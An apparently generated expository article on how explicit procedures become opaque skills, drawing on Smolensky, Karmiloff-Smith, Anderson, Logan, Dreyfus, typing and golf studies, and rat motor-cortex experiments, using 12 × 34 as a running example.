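# How explicit procedures become opaque skills in people and neural networks

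## What makes a learned system a white box or a black box?

A learned system is anything that gained its ability to do a task from experience, such as a child who has practised sums, a pianist, or a neural network trained on examples. It can do the task by following an explicit procedure, a method written as separate steps that a person can read, check and change. It can also do the task through a skill that produces right answers without visible steps. People often start with a procedure and end with a skill, and researchers can train neural networks to do the same.

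To work out 12 × 34 longhand, a pupil multiplies 12 by 4 and writes 48, multiplies 12 by 30 and writes 360, then adds the two lines to get 408. If she forgets the zero and writes 36 instead of 360, she gets 84, and anyone who reads her work can find the bad line and correct it. A trained network given the same two numbers might output 408 at once, without showing any intermediate steps. If it output 418 instead, nobody could tell from that number alone whether it had made a carrying error or used a method unlike longhand.

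The pupil at her page is a white-box system, meaning that other people can inspect and understand each of its intermediate steps. The network looks like a black box, but people use that phrase for two different situations. In the first, they have no access to the inside of the system. Customers are in this position when a company sells a model's answers over the internet but keeps the model on its own servers. So is the user of a sealed pocket calculator, although its designers could explain every circuit. In the second situation, people have access but still do not understand the system. Anyone can download an open-weight language model and print every number in it without learning how it arrived at 408. Publishing the weights gives people access but does very little to help them understand. The study of skill is concerned with understanding, so a black-box system here is a learned system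 that people can use but whose intermediate steps they do not understand, even if every weight is visible.

Investigators can use a network's internal numbers without understanding them. The web page *Grey-Box Techniques* catalogues methods that treat these numbers as a list of uninterpreted features. For instance, an investigator can change one internal value and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the value matters for that input, but the test doesn't show what the value means.

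### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight, and each unit has a number called its activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. For example, if two units with activations 2 and 3 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2. If the function turns negative sums into zero, the third unit's activation is 0. Units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, the last produces the answer, and the units in between are called hidden units.

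Training sets the weights, which then usually stay fixed while the network is in use, whereas activations change with every input. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) compared the weights to the program in a conventional computer, because they hold whatever the network has learned. But nobody writes this program. A learning procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error on sample inputs paired with the right outputs, without specifying what the hidden units should compute. A network can therefore learn to output 408 for 12 × 34 without anyone having decided what intermediate steps it should use.

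The middle of a network is also hard to read because of how networks code information. A network typically uses a distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps code many items, so there may be no single unit for "carry the one". In Smolensky's example, a model that learned English past tenses, the input for the word "go" was a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". He called this kind of coding subsymbolic, meaning that many numerical quantities represent the content together and none of them stands for a rule or a concept on its own.

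Most of today's large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. The model first cuts its text into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or groups of digits) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes how much every earlier position should contribute, then adds a mixture of their information weighted by those amounts. This lets the position where the answer to "12 × 34 =" will begin receive information about both factors. An MLP layer works on each position separately, using the same kinds of weighted sums and nonlinear functions as the small example above. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

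A forward pass is one run of a language model from input to output. It goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations can follow one another before the next token appears, however hard the sum. The model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which are called a chain of thought. To work out 12 × 34, for example, it might first write "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360". Those tokens become part of its input, so later passes can use the 48 and the 360 instead of computing them again. The same network, with the same weights, can therefore do 12 × 34 with or without readable steps.

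### Smolensky's two processors

Long before today's language models, Smolensky distinguished two ways a mind might carry out a task. In one, a conscious rule interpreter follows verbal instructions one at a time. He argued that cultures put so much of their knowledge into this form because many people can access a written rule, different people can check whether someone has applied it correctly, and a novice can use it with hardly any experience of the subject. Longhand multiplication, laws and an organisation's rules all fit this description. He saw an ordinary digital computer as a machine that follows the same sort of instructions faster and with perfect reliability.

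The intuitive processor handles nearly everything else that people do well, such as perception, practised movement, fluent speech and a chess player's sense of a good move. Smolensky rejected the idea that it runs the same rules as the interpreter, only quickly and unconsciously, which he called the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, someone who multiplies fluently still goes through 48, 360 and 408 without noticing. He denied both that the intuitive processor works through rules in sequence and that its elements stand for the concepts a person consciously uses, such as "tens digit" or "carry" in multiplication.

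In its place he proposed that the intuitive processor is a network of the kind described above. Its state at any moment is a list of activations, its knowledge is the set of weights, and a concept such as "tens digit" is a pattern over many units. Only a description at the level of units and weights can be exact. A description in terms of rules can still be useful, but it will be incomplete, informal or approximate. He compared the two descriptions to quantum and classical mechanics, because classical mechanics gives good answers over a wide range but is not exact.

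Smolensky thought the two pictures were different even though a computer can simulate a network and a network can imitate a computer. A program that simulates a network manipulates symbols, but they stand for activations and weights, not for digits and carries. The dispute is over the level at which a complete and exact account can be given, and simulating one machine on another doesn't change that level.

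Smolensky said that his purpose was to formulate the position, not to argue its scientific merits. He listed reasons why researchers had become dissatisfied with the alternative: programs built from expert rules were too brittle to match human expertise, getting experts to state their rules seemed impractical in many fields, and the approach had contributed almost nothing to understanding how the brain represents knowledge. These complaints about a research programme do not show that any particular skill lacks the steps, and he called the preference for networks a hunch that could not be assessed for at least a decade.

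He did offer a mechanism for the passage from rule to skill, and it explains why he expected the skill to be a different thing from the rule. Suppose that a network can handle language well enough to store a verbal rule as a pattern of activity. It can then retrieve the rule, carry it out, retrieve the next and so work slowly through a problem. Each problem it solves this way is also a training example, and the ordinary learning procedure uses these examples to build weights that lead straight from problem to answer. In the end the direct route finishes before the first rule has come back from memory. Partway through practice some rules still come up while others no longer get the chance, rather as a pupil may know at once that 12 × 4 is 48 and still have to remind herself about the zero. Nothing in this process compresses or speeds up the rule. The rule supplies the practice, and the practice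 builds something else beside it. (How far human learners follow this course is a matter for experiments on automatic skill.)

The two forms of knowledge also differ in how they are learned and how much they depend on context. A person can memorise a rule in minutes, and it means the same thing in any context. The direct weights take long experience to build and depend heavily on what else they are used for. Smolensky gave the example of a child who says "went" correctly, then learns many regular verbs and starts saying "goed". On the network account, the weights that produced "went" worked only while the vocabulary was small, and learning the new verbs disrupted them.

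Smolensky held that when a network applies rules one at a time, those rules describe it fairly precisely, and that only the intuitive part cannot be described this way. Most networks in 1988 could not interpret rules at all. A language model that writes out a chain of thought comes close to the arrangement he imagined, in which an opaque network carries out a readable sequence of steps. Researchers still have to test separately whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

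### Procedures that run only as a whole

Smolensky describes how rules become skills. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith studied the reverse, in children who could already do something and only later came to understand how. She called this representational redescription. *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) describes its levels. At the implicit level, a child's knowledge is contained in a procedure, and nothing outside that procedure can use it. At an intermediate level, the knowledge is more accessible, but the child still cannot put it into words. At the highest level, it is conscious and the child may be able to state it.

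Karmiloff-Smith's informal example was learning a piece of music. A beginner puts notes and phrases together until she can play the piece through, but at first she can change little except perhaps the volume of the whole piece. Later she can start from the middle, shift the emphasis or improvise, because she has gained access to the parts of a procedure that was previously available to the rest of her mind only as one unit.

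In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, mastering a task, rather than failing at it, triggers redescription. The child keeps the older version of her knowledge alongside the new one, and her performance can even get worse for a while. *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) recounts Karmiloff-Smith's example from French, where "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use the phrase correctly. Some then go through a phase of saying "un de mouchoir" when they mean the number, which is wrong but marks a difference they have begun to notice. Later they drop the extra word and sound just as they did at the start, although on Karmiloff-Smith's account something different now produces their speech. If that is right, we cannot tell from correct answers alone what kind of knowledge produced them.

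Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied the theory to neural networks in a 1993 paper, *The Cognizer's Innards*. They argued, in the passage that McClelland quotes, that networks modelled children's initial learning rather well, but that a network's learning ends with implicit knowledge, which is where redescription starts in people. Abrahamsen (1993) replied in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* that if a simple network learns a task that people do in several steps, it may give all the right outputs while its activity from layer to layer matches none of those steps. She allowed that engineers can chain several networks together so that each does one step, and suggested that human skills might be built this way, with practice merely hard-wiring the links between steps that stay separate. A network with many layers could in principle also develop its own stages for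 12 × 34, and one has to look inside to find out whether it has.

Abrahamsen also doubted that children analyse their own procedures. The evidence offered that they do includes a drawing task in which an experimenter asks for "a man that does not exist". Children at first cannot alter their usual drawing routine, then manage to leave out a leg, and later swap an arm for a leg. According to the redescription theory, the child has made the parts of the routine explicit. Abrahamsen suggested instead that the child had ideas of "leg" and "arm" before learning to draw a person, and has now learned to use them to work out where to divide a routine that had become "more accessible than its parts". Carassa and Tirassa (1994) made a related objection, that the theory concerns how people use knowledge and not how their minds represent it.

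The disagreement also applies to arithmetic. A fluent adult who explains how she got 408 may have got the steps by examining the skill itself. She may equally be reciting the method she learned at school and has remembered ever since, and her explanation would sound the same. Abrahamsen's account assumes fewer mechanisms, and it predicts that people will have trouble explaining a skill if they never had the concepts for it.

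Attempts to build redescription into networks have only partly succeeded. Brook used networks that add units as they learn and found some transfer of knowledge between counting tasks, but a further study suggested that transfer depended on how similar the tasks looked. McClelland describes later work with Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activity specifies the weights of a second network, so that changing the pattern changes the skill. Their system learned to turn a strategy for winning a game into one for losing it, and could then do the same for games outside its training. But McClelland concedes that Lampinen arranged this. The network did not start redescribing its knowledge on its own, whereas Karmiloff-Smith believed that children do.

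### What a teacher can show

The difference between a procedure and a skill matters most when one system has to learn from another. In machine learning, the teacher is the system whose behaviour supplies the training signal, and the student is the system trained on it. An explicit teacher can show its steps. For 12 × 34, it can give the intermediate results 48 and 360 and the answer 408, and if the student answers 84, it can point out the zero missing from 360. An opaque teacher can show only the problem and the answer. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The student then has to find its own method of getting from the problem to the answer. It could split the first factor and add 340 to 68, or it could memorize the answer, and nobody could tell from this one example which method it used.

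Smolensky described the same dependence from the student's side. A learner that can follow rules can use them to generate its own practice in a new field, but a network that cannot needs a teacher to produce examples.

Examples can be at least as useful to a learner as an explicit rule. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) reports data from a 1989 experiment by Stanley and colleagues in which people ran a simulated sugar factory. Workforce and output each had twelve levels, and the player tried to hold output at a target by choosing the workforce. A hidden formula set the new output to 2 × workforce − previous output, plus a random error of up to one level. Some players received a rule, which was to choose the workforce level halfway between the current output and the target. If P is the current output and T the target, this rule sets the workforce to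 (P + T)/2, so the new output is (P + T) − P = T, apart from the random error and any rounding. Other players saw twelve correct pairs of input and output and no rule.

Players without help were on target in about 2.0 trials out of 10, compared with 4.0 for those given the rule and 4.6 for those given the examples. In a second version, where the player had to keep a simulated person friendly, the figures were 2.9, 5.9 and 5.3, in the same order. Both kinds of help worked, and neither was clearly better. The rule helped surprisingly little, since by the arithmetic above a player who applied it on every trial should have been on target most of the time. Players who were told the procedure evidently did not carry it out reliably. The task was also tiny. Twelve examples can cover a good part of a problem with twelve levels, whereas the longhand rule handles all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit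 numbers and all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

### A range between two ends

White box and black box are the ends of a range, and most real systems lie between them. Slusarz and Sun built a model of human learning with two levels, a network for implicit skill and a set of readable rules for explicit knowledge, and assumed that both contribute to most tasks. They claimed only that the knowledge in the network is less accessible than the rules. Indirect methods that transform the network's internal patterns may still recover some of that knowledge.

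A system can also be readable in one part and opaque in another. *Grey-Box Techniques* describes replacing only the top layers of a network with a model that people can follow, and compares the result to a doctor who says that a patch of skin is worrying because it is dark and irregular. A colleague can argue with her stated reason, but she may be able to explain what counts as "irregular" only by pointing to cases. Similarly, a reader can check every line of a language model's chain of thought, but the forward passes that produced those lines remain opaque.

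Even longhand multiplication is partly a black box. A pupil who writes 48 under 12 × 34 as the first partial product usually recalls that 4 × 2 = 8 rather than working it out by counting, so she has no further steps to show if someone asks how she got the 8.

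## How do people turn instructions into automatic skill?

Most pupils who know at once that 4 × 2 is 8 once had to count it out. Psychologists have two main accounts of what practice changes. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that the steps of a procedure merge until hardly any are left. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that the procedure stays unchanged, but people stop using it because they remember the answers. Smolensky's idea that practice builds a direct route alongside the rules is closer to Logan's account. Neither Anderson's account nor Logan's depends on which brain circuits are involved.

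### Rules that merge

Anderson's computer model of thinking, ACT, holds facts, such as 4 + 6 = 10, and production rules of the form "IF this is the situation, THEN do that". In his account, new instructions always enter the mind as facts. A pupil who has just heard how to do longhand multiplication has no rules for it yet, so she uses her general rules for following instructions. She recalls an instruction, works out what it refers to on the page, carries it out and recalls the next one. This is slow, and it fills her working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once.

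Anderson thought there was a good reason to start with facts rather than rules. A person can examine a fact and reject it, but a rule acts as soon as its condition is met. He imagined telling a gullible child that if you want something, you can assume it has happened. A child who stored this as a fact would soon find that it was false and ignore it. If the child stored it directly as a rule, he would never try to get anything again.

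With practice, the facts turn into rules that do the job directly. Anderson called this knowledge compilation, and the last stage of 12 × 34, where the pupil adds 48 and 360, is enough to show how it works. The units column gives 8. The tens column holds 4 and 6, and the hundreds column holds only a 3. Suppose that she already has these rules:

- Rule A: IF a column holds two digits and a remembered fact gives their sum, THEN note the sum.
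- Rule B: IF the noted sum is 10 or more, THEN write its last digit and note a carry of 1.
- Rule C: IF there is a carry of 1, the next column holds one digit, and a remembered fact gives that digit plus 1, THEN write the result.

Rule A makes her note 10. Rule B makes her write 0 and note the carry, and Rule C makes her write 4, which completes 408. If someone stopped her halfway, she could report the 10 or the carry.

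The first part of compilation is composition, which merges rules that regularly follow one another into a single rule. Merging A and B gives "IF a column holds two digits and a remembered fact gives a sum of 10 or more, THEN write the last digit and note a carry of 1". The pupil no longer notes the sum separately. Merging this rule with C means she no longer notes the carry either, because she writes both digits at once. The new rule still works for any suitable digits, but she has to recall that 4 + 6 = 10 and 3 + 1 = 4 each time she uses it.

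The other part, proceduralization, removes that need by building the facts into the rule. The result is "IF the tens column holds 4 and 6 and the hundreds column holds 3, THEN write 0 in the tens column and 4 in the hundreds". The pupil is now faster, but the rule works only for these digits. It also contains neither the sum of 10 nor the carry, so if she had learned to write 3 instead of 4, a teacher could not trace the mistake to a forgotten carry.

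Composition can shorten a procedure quickly. If every neighbouring pair of rules merges in each round, eight rules become four, then two, then one. If each round leaves a proportion *a* of the rules, *N* rules shrink to *N* × *a*ⁿ after *n* rounds. Working memory limits this merging, because a merged rule can apply only if the person has everything in its condition in mind at once. Proceduralization shortens the conditions, which allows more merging.

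Anderson's example was dialling a telephone number. Someone who dials Mary's number starts by recalling it and dialling one digit after another, and ends up with a single rule that says to dial 432-2815 when the goal is to call Mary. Some people can then dial a number that they can no longer recite. Anderson thought they forget the number because they no longer need to recall it, rather than because compilation erases it. On this view, a skill can be opaque to the people who have it both because the merged rule has no steps to report and because they may have forgotten the facts they first learned.

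Some of his evidence came from a student learning geometry. The first time the student needed the rule that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them match, he reread the rule, identified its parts one at a time and repeatedly lost track of what he had worked out. Four problems later, he saw almost at once that the same rule applied, and he no longer recited it. The diagram was new, so he can't have just remembered the answer. But this is only one student, and we can't tell from his remarks whether his steps had merged or were just going by too fast to mention.

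Anderson also used composition to explain an experiment by Luchins. People solved a series of problems in which they proved two angles equal by first proving two triangles congruent. When they then got a problem with a much shorter solution, many still proved the triangles congruent first, and they did so more often than people who had not done the series. According to Anderson, the practised steps had merged into one strong rule that took precedence over the short method. Half a dozen problems produced this effect, whereas people needed hundreds of trials to learn to search for familiar letters automatically. He inferred that steps merge quickly and that people form rules for particular items more slowly.

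Not everyone agrees that the steps merge. Carlson (1989) argued from practice experiments that they stay organised as they were and only get faster. Abrahamsen similarly suggested that practice hard-wires the links between separate steps. The success of teaching by rules doesn't settle this. Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, described computer tutors that divide a course into about 500 rules and estimate which of them each student knows. These estimates predicted how well students did on complex problems, such as writing a short program, and students learned faster when the tutor identified what was wrong with a particular step than when it only flagged a mistake. Rules therefore seem useful for describing what a student has learned so far, but an expert may no longer use them as separate units.

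### Answers that pile up

In Logan's theory, a skill becomes automatic as people come to remember answers instead of working them out, while the procedure itself stays the same. He assumed that whenever people pay attention to a problem, they store a separate memory of it along with their response, and that these memories start to come back whenever they meet the problem again. Meanwhile, they can work out the answer with the procedure, which he called the algorithm. They respond with whichever answer comes first. A child who keeps counting out 4 × 2 stores more and more memories of getting 8, until one of them nearly always comes back before the child finishes counting.

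More memories make for a faster answer because only the fastest one matters. Suppose that the chance of a single retrieval taking longer than time *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*a*)ᵏ)

where *a* sets the scale of the retrieval times and *k* sets the shape of their distribution. Statisticians call this a Weibull distribution. If there are *n* independent memories, the fastest takes longer than *t* only if all of them do, so we multiply the chance by itself *n* times and get

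exp(−*n*(*t*/*a*)ᵏ).

This is the same distribution with *a* replaced by *a* × *n*^(−1/*k*), so the average time shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 2, four stored memories halve the retrieval time, since 4^(−1/2) = 1/2. Halving it again takes sixteen memories, so early practice helps much more than later practice. A curve of this form, called a power law, fits the speed-up in many skills, from rolling cigars to proving theorems.

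The algorithm wins less and less often, although it does not get slower. In the simplest case, where *k* = 1 and the algorithm takes as long on average as one retrieval, it wins one race in *n* + 1 against *n* memories, or one in five against four. Logan also simulated races with algorithms of various speeds. On average, the algorithm won 21 per cent of the time after 16 encounters with a problem and 16 per cent after 32.

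Other theories also predicted that average times would follow a power law, but Logan's further predicted that the spread of times would shrink at the same rate as the average, because the whole distribution shrinks. He tested this in experiments where people decided whether strings of letters were English words. The prediction held well, since forcing the curves for the average and the spread to share one exponent made the fit hardly any worse. As he admitted, this does not refute the rival theories, which made no prediction about the spread.

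His alphabet-arithmetic experiment more closely resembled how children learn sums. People saw equations such as A + 2 = C and had to say whether they were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra letter typically added 400 to 500 milliseconds. Each person practised 80 problems, which combined ten letters from one half of the alphabet with four numbers to add (2, 3, 4 and 5), in true and false versions. Each problem came up 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so people had apparently stopped counting.

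In a thirteenth session, the same people got letters from the other half of the alphabet. They became much slower, and each extra letter they had to count again added about 400 milliseconds. Even after 5,760 practice trials, they counted at nearly the usual beginner's speed. They had learned specific facts, such as A + 2 = C, but very little about how to count from one letter to a later one.

The results did not fit the theory perfectly. Logan's equations allow only a smooth curve, but when people had to add 5, their times dropped suddenly after about 24 presentations. Many of them said they had set out to memorise these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. People had therefore memorised some of the answers on purpose, rather than learning them all as a by-product of counting.

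Logan also proposed an explanation for why people can't describe how they perform an automatic skill. A person can notice each stage of an algorithm, but retrieving an answer is a single step with no intermediate stages to notice. In Anderson's account, the intermediate results disappear when the steps merge into one rule, whereas in Logan's a person can still produce them by going back to counting.

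### What happens with a new problem

Suppose a pupil has practised 12 × 34 for weeks and now tries 13 × 34. In Logan's theory, her memories of the answer, 408, don't help. In Anderson's theory, her practice helps if compilation has produced a merged rule that still has blanks for the digits, but not if it has gone further and built the digits in. Anderson added a process called generalization, in which the mind compares two specific rules and keeps what they have in common. For example, a child with one rule for saying "My coat" and another for "My ball" could form a rule for saying "my" with any object.

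The alphabet arithmetic results favored Logan's theory, because practice on one half of the alphabet helped so little with the other half. But they are weaker evidence against Anderson's theory than they seem, because his theory also produces rules for particular items. These rules race against the general ones, and the faster rule determines the response. After enough repetition, a rule such as "IF the problem is A + 2, THEN answer C" behaves just like a stored answer. The results of the thirteenth session do count against the idea that people had also acquired a much faster general way of counting.

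Logan also looked for evidence of separate memories. In one experiment, some people made the same decision each time they saw a string of letters, while others alternated between deciding whether it was a word and whether they could pronounce it. In the group that began with the word decision, alternating reduced the benefit of seeing the strings again. But people who had alternated could estimate how often each string had appeared just as well as people who hadn't. They seemed to have kept a record of every encounter, even when the records did not make them faster. Logan acknowledged that a theory combining such records with a single link that grows stronger would also fit the results.

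Logan's claim that the algorithm and memory race each other has less support. Rickard gave people made-up arithmetic to practise and found that they had switched completely to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. Their learning was highly specific to those problems, as Logan would expect. But no single power law fitted the whole course of practice, because calculating followed one power law and remembering followed another. Rickard concluded that people use either the algorithm or memory on a given attempt, rather than running both at once.

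Other tasks let people use both rules and remembered examples. In one, people memorise sentences such as "Hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1", then learn that each sport stands for a rule, which for hockey is to add two to the day and take two from the hour. They can answer a question about a new pair of games by applying the rule, or a repeated question by remembering the earlier answer, and Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) found that people did both. With practice, people became better at applying the rules in the direction they had practised, so someone used to predicting the second game was slower at working back to the first. Direction matters less for remembered examples. In an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg, cited by Anderson and colleagues, people who had practised only a few alphabet sums could answer them quickly in reverse.

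By the late 1990s, Anderson's own model had taken in much of Logan's idea. Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen, in *ACT-R Symposium*, describe ACT-R, the successor to ACT. When it finishes a problem, it stores the problem and the solution as a new fact, and each fact has an activation, a number that rises whenever the model retrieves the fact and makes it quicker to find next time. In the version they describe, the model learns a new rule only after it has set itself the goal of understanding how it reached a solution. (Later work on ACT-R returned to merging rules directly.)

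Lebiere and colleagues tested the idea of stored answers on the simulated sugar factory. Their model began with a few simple rules, such as hiring a few more workers when output was too low. It stored what happened on every trial and relied increasingly on these memories. If no memory matched the situation exactly, the model could use a similar one at a penalty. This removed a limitation of Logan's original theory, in which earlier problems helped only with identical ones. The model matched people's scores about as well as an earlier one based on Logan's theory, and it needed fewer special assumptions.

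Few people meet 12 × 34 often enough to memorise 408 as a single item, but longhand multiplication reuses the same hundred products of single digits. Logan pointed out that once people trust their memory, they rearrange harder problems so that they can solve the parts from memory. Someone practised at longhand would then apply an explicit procedure to remembered facts, and would have no trouble with new numbers. On Anderson's account, they would also have merged some of the carrying and writing steps, and would find it harder to say what they did between one written digit and the next.

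### What typists and golfers know

Typing is a good test of what people can say about their own skills, because researchers can check their answers against the keyboard. Snyder, Ashitaka, Shimada and colleagues (2014), in *What Skilled Typists Don't Know about the QWERTY Keyboard*, gave 100 people a short typing test, on which they averaged 72 words a minute with 94 per cent accuracy. The typists then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, and put only about 15 of the 26 in the right place.

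The typists might once have known all the positions and forgotten them, like the caller who can dial Mary's number but not recite it. To test this, the researchers gave skilled typists about two hours of lessons on the Dvorak keyboard, which has a different layout. Afterwards, the typists knew the Dvorak positions no better or worse than the QWERTY positions they had used for years. So even beginners may never know all the positions at once. This is some evidence against the view that a skill always starts as facts. But a learner can look at the keyboard or the lesson on the screen, and needs to remember each position only long enough to press the key.

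Attending to the details of typing also makes it worse. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*, Logan and Crump (2009) asked skilled typists to type single words, telling them before each one whether to type all of it or only the letters that belong to one hand. The typists were markedly slower and less accurate when they typed only one hand's letters. They managed well when colours showed them which letters to type, so the problem was not leaving letters out. The instruction about hands impaired their typing even when they had no keystrokes to hold back.

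Logan and Crump explained this with two loops of control. An outer loop selects the word to type, and an inner loop turns the word into finger movements. The typist knows which word she is typing but not which hand types each letter, so she has to slow the inner loop down to observe it. On this explanation, the inner loop still goes through a sequence of steps, one for each key, but the typist can't readily access them.

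The same two psychologists found that the loops can register different mistakes. In *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010), they secretly corrected some typing errors on the screen and inserted others. Typists took credit for the corrections and blame for the inserted errors, but their fingers slowed down only after mistakes they had actually made, including the corrected ones. A typist's timing is therefore a better guide than her own report to what her fingers have done.

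In *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001), Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr had expert and novice golfers describe how to putt in general and then describe a putt they had just made. Experts had plenty to say about putting in general but remembered less than novices about the particular putt. In further experiments, people practised either putting or a version of alphabet arithmetic and then had to perform under pressure. Pressure made their putting worse but not their arithmetic. Putting did not get worse for people who had practised in front of a camera, and so had got used to watching themselves, but it did for people who had practised with a distracting second task. Beilock and Carr concluded that pressure makes people attend to the steps of their skill, and that this harms performance only when they normally use the skill without such attention.

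That conclusion relies on a guess about what pressure does to attention. A later study with Clare MacMahon and Janet Starkes, *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), controlled attention directly. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while doing an unrelated listening task than while monitoring their own swing. Football players then dribbled a ball through cones while either listening for a word or keeping track of which side of the foot had touched the ball. Novices did better when they attended to their feet. Experienced players did better with the distraction when they used their right foot, but with their weaker left foot they gained from paying attention, as the novices did. Since the same players showed both patterns, the difference must come from how well practised the movement is.

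These are mostly fast movements, and multiplication may work differently. A pupil who writes down the intermediate results 48 and 360 can check them without losing her place.

### Do experts still follow rules?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, went further than either Anderson or Logan. In *Mind Over Machine* (1986) they divided the path to expertise into five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice at chess follows rules about features anyone can point to, such as how many pieces each side has. An advanced beginner starts to notice things that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a plan and works out how to carry it through. A proficient player immediately sees what the position calls for but still has to think about how to do it, while an expert immediately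 sees which move to make.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) argued in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that there is no reason to think the beginner's rules play any part in what the expert does. An expert can recall the rules and follow them again, but she will then play as haltingly as she did as a beginner. The early rules still leave an imprint on the final skill, because they shape the experience that changes the brain. But the Dreyfuses held that nobody could find that imprint by looking at the expert's brain, even in principle. Their view resembles Smolensky's account of how rules become skills.

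They gave several reasons. Experts respond very fast and are rarely aware of applying a theory. Like Smolensky, they pointed to the failures of computer programs built from experts' rules. They also noted that trained neural networks could behave with some intelligence, although nobody could interpret their workings as applying a theory. The networks show that skill without rules is possible, but not that human experts have this kind of skill. A program may also fail because its programmers wrote down the wrong rules.

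The Dreyfuses also rejected the idea that experts compare each situation with thousands of stored cases. They asked how an expert would decide which cases were similar and what she would do if those cases disagreed. They also thought the brain did not seem to store experiences separately. Logan's experiment on how often people had seen each string is some evidence that the brain does store them separately, at least for strings of letters. ACT-R's penalty for imperfect matches is one answer to the similarity question, although the modeller still has to specify what counts as similar.

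The most common reply is that experts do think things through. The Dreyfuses partly agreed. They said that when experts have time to deliberate, they think less about rules than about whether their past experience applies and whether they have overlooked another way of seeing the situation. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson, Charness and colleagues (2012) tested how much deliberation helps. They gave chess problems to experts and weaker players, and used a strong chess program to compare the move each player first favoured with the one they chose after deliberating. Both groups chose better moves after deliberating, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

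So an expert's skill involves more than her first idea, even in chess, the Dreyfuses' favourite example. But they could still be right about the beginner's rules, because a master who works out that one capture leads to another is reasoning step by step without necessarily using anything from her first chess book.

### Skill first, rules later

In all these accounts the learner starts from instructions or a known procedure. People also pick up skills that nobody has explained to them, and some people work out the rules afterwards. Ron Sun's CLARION, the two-level model that Slusarz and Sun applied to human learning, allows for both orders. *From Implicit Skills to Explicit Knowledge* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 2001) describes how it can learn from the bottom up. A neural network on the lower level learns by trial and error which actions succeed. When an action succeeds, the upper level stores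 a rule for taking it in exactly that situation. CLARION then tries the rule with fewer conditions, keeps the broader version if it continues to work, and narrows it again if it doesn't. Rules can also come from outside, and the network then learns from experience as CLARION applies them, much as Smolensky's intuitive processor does.

CLARION shows that a system can extract rules from its own skill, but its designers built in the part that writes them. Evidence that people do something similar comes from experiments such as a 1989 study of the sugar factory, in which Stanley and colleagues also asked players to explain the task for someone else to use. The players' own scores improved well before their explanations helped others much. Part of that delay may have come from the difficulty of putting advice into words, which experts also face when they teach.

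Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave second-graders sums such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the shortcut is to ignore both fives. They timed the children on every problem and asked them straight afterwards how they had solved it. Nearly nine in ten children began answering too fast to have added and subtracted, while still saying they had. Most of them did not report the shortcut until later.

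## Does one part of the brain teach another?

Smolensky supposed that a slow, rule-following process supplies the practice from which a fast one learns. Some neuroscientists have similarly proposed that a flexible brain circuit drives a new behaviour at first, and that its activity trains a second circuit, which later runs the behaviour alone. One way to test this is to remove the first circuit. If the proposal is right, an animal that loses it before training should fail to learn the behaviour, while one that loses it after training should perform the behaviour much as before.

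### Rats that kept their skill

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, ran this test on the motor cortex. Most scientists thought this part of the brain's surface stored and ran learned movements. The rats earned a drop of water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The apparatus rewarded a wide range of intervals at first, then a narrower one. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the rats took 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn the task. Each rat filled the gap with its own routine, such as scratching the wall, and repeated it almost exactly every time. The task required precise timing but not fine control of the paws, so a rat that had merely become clumsy could still do it.

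One group of rats learned the task and then lost the motor cortex. They had ten days without practice, so they can't have relearned their personal routines, but on their first day back they went through the same ones as before. The damage had a significant effect in only 1 of 11 rats, according to slides by the study's senior author (Ölveczky, 2015, *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*). A second group of 11 lost the motor cortex before any training, and the researchers compared them with 15 intact rats. The rats without a motor cortex pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing stayed erratic through months of training and they never mastered the task. Kawai and colleagues suggested that the motor cortex had been "tutoring" circuits deeper in the brain.

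The experiment shows that the rats needed the motor cortex to learn the skill and that other circuits could run it once learned. It doesn't show that the motor cortex ran the skill first, because the motor cortex might only have supplied information that the other circuits needed in order to learn it.

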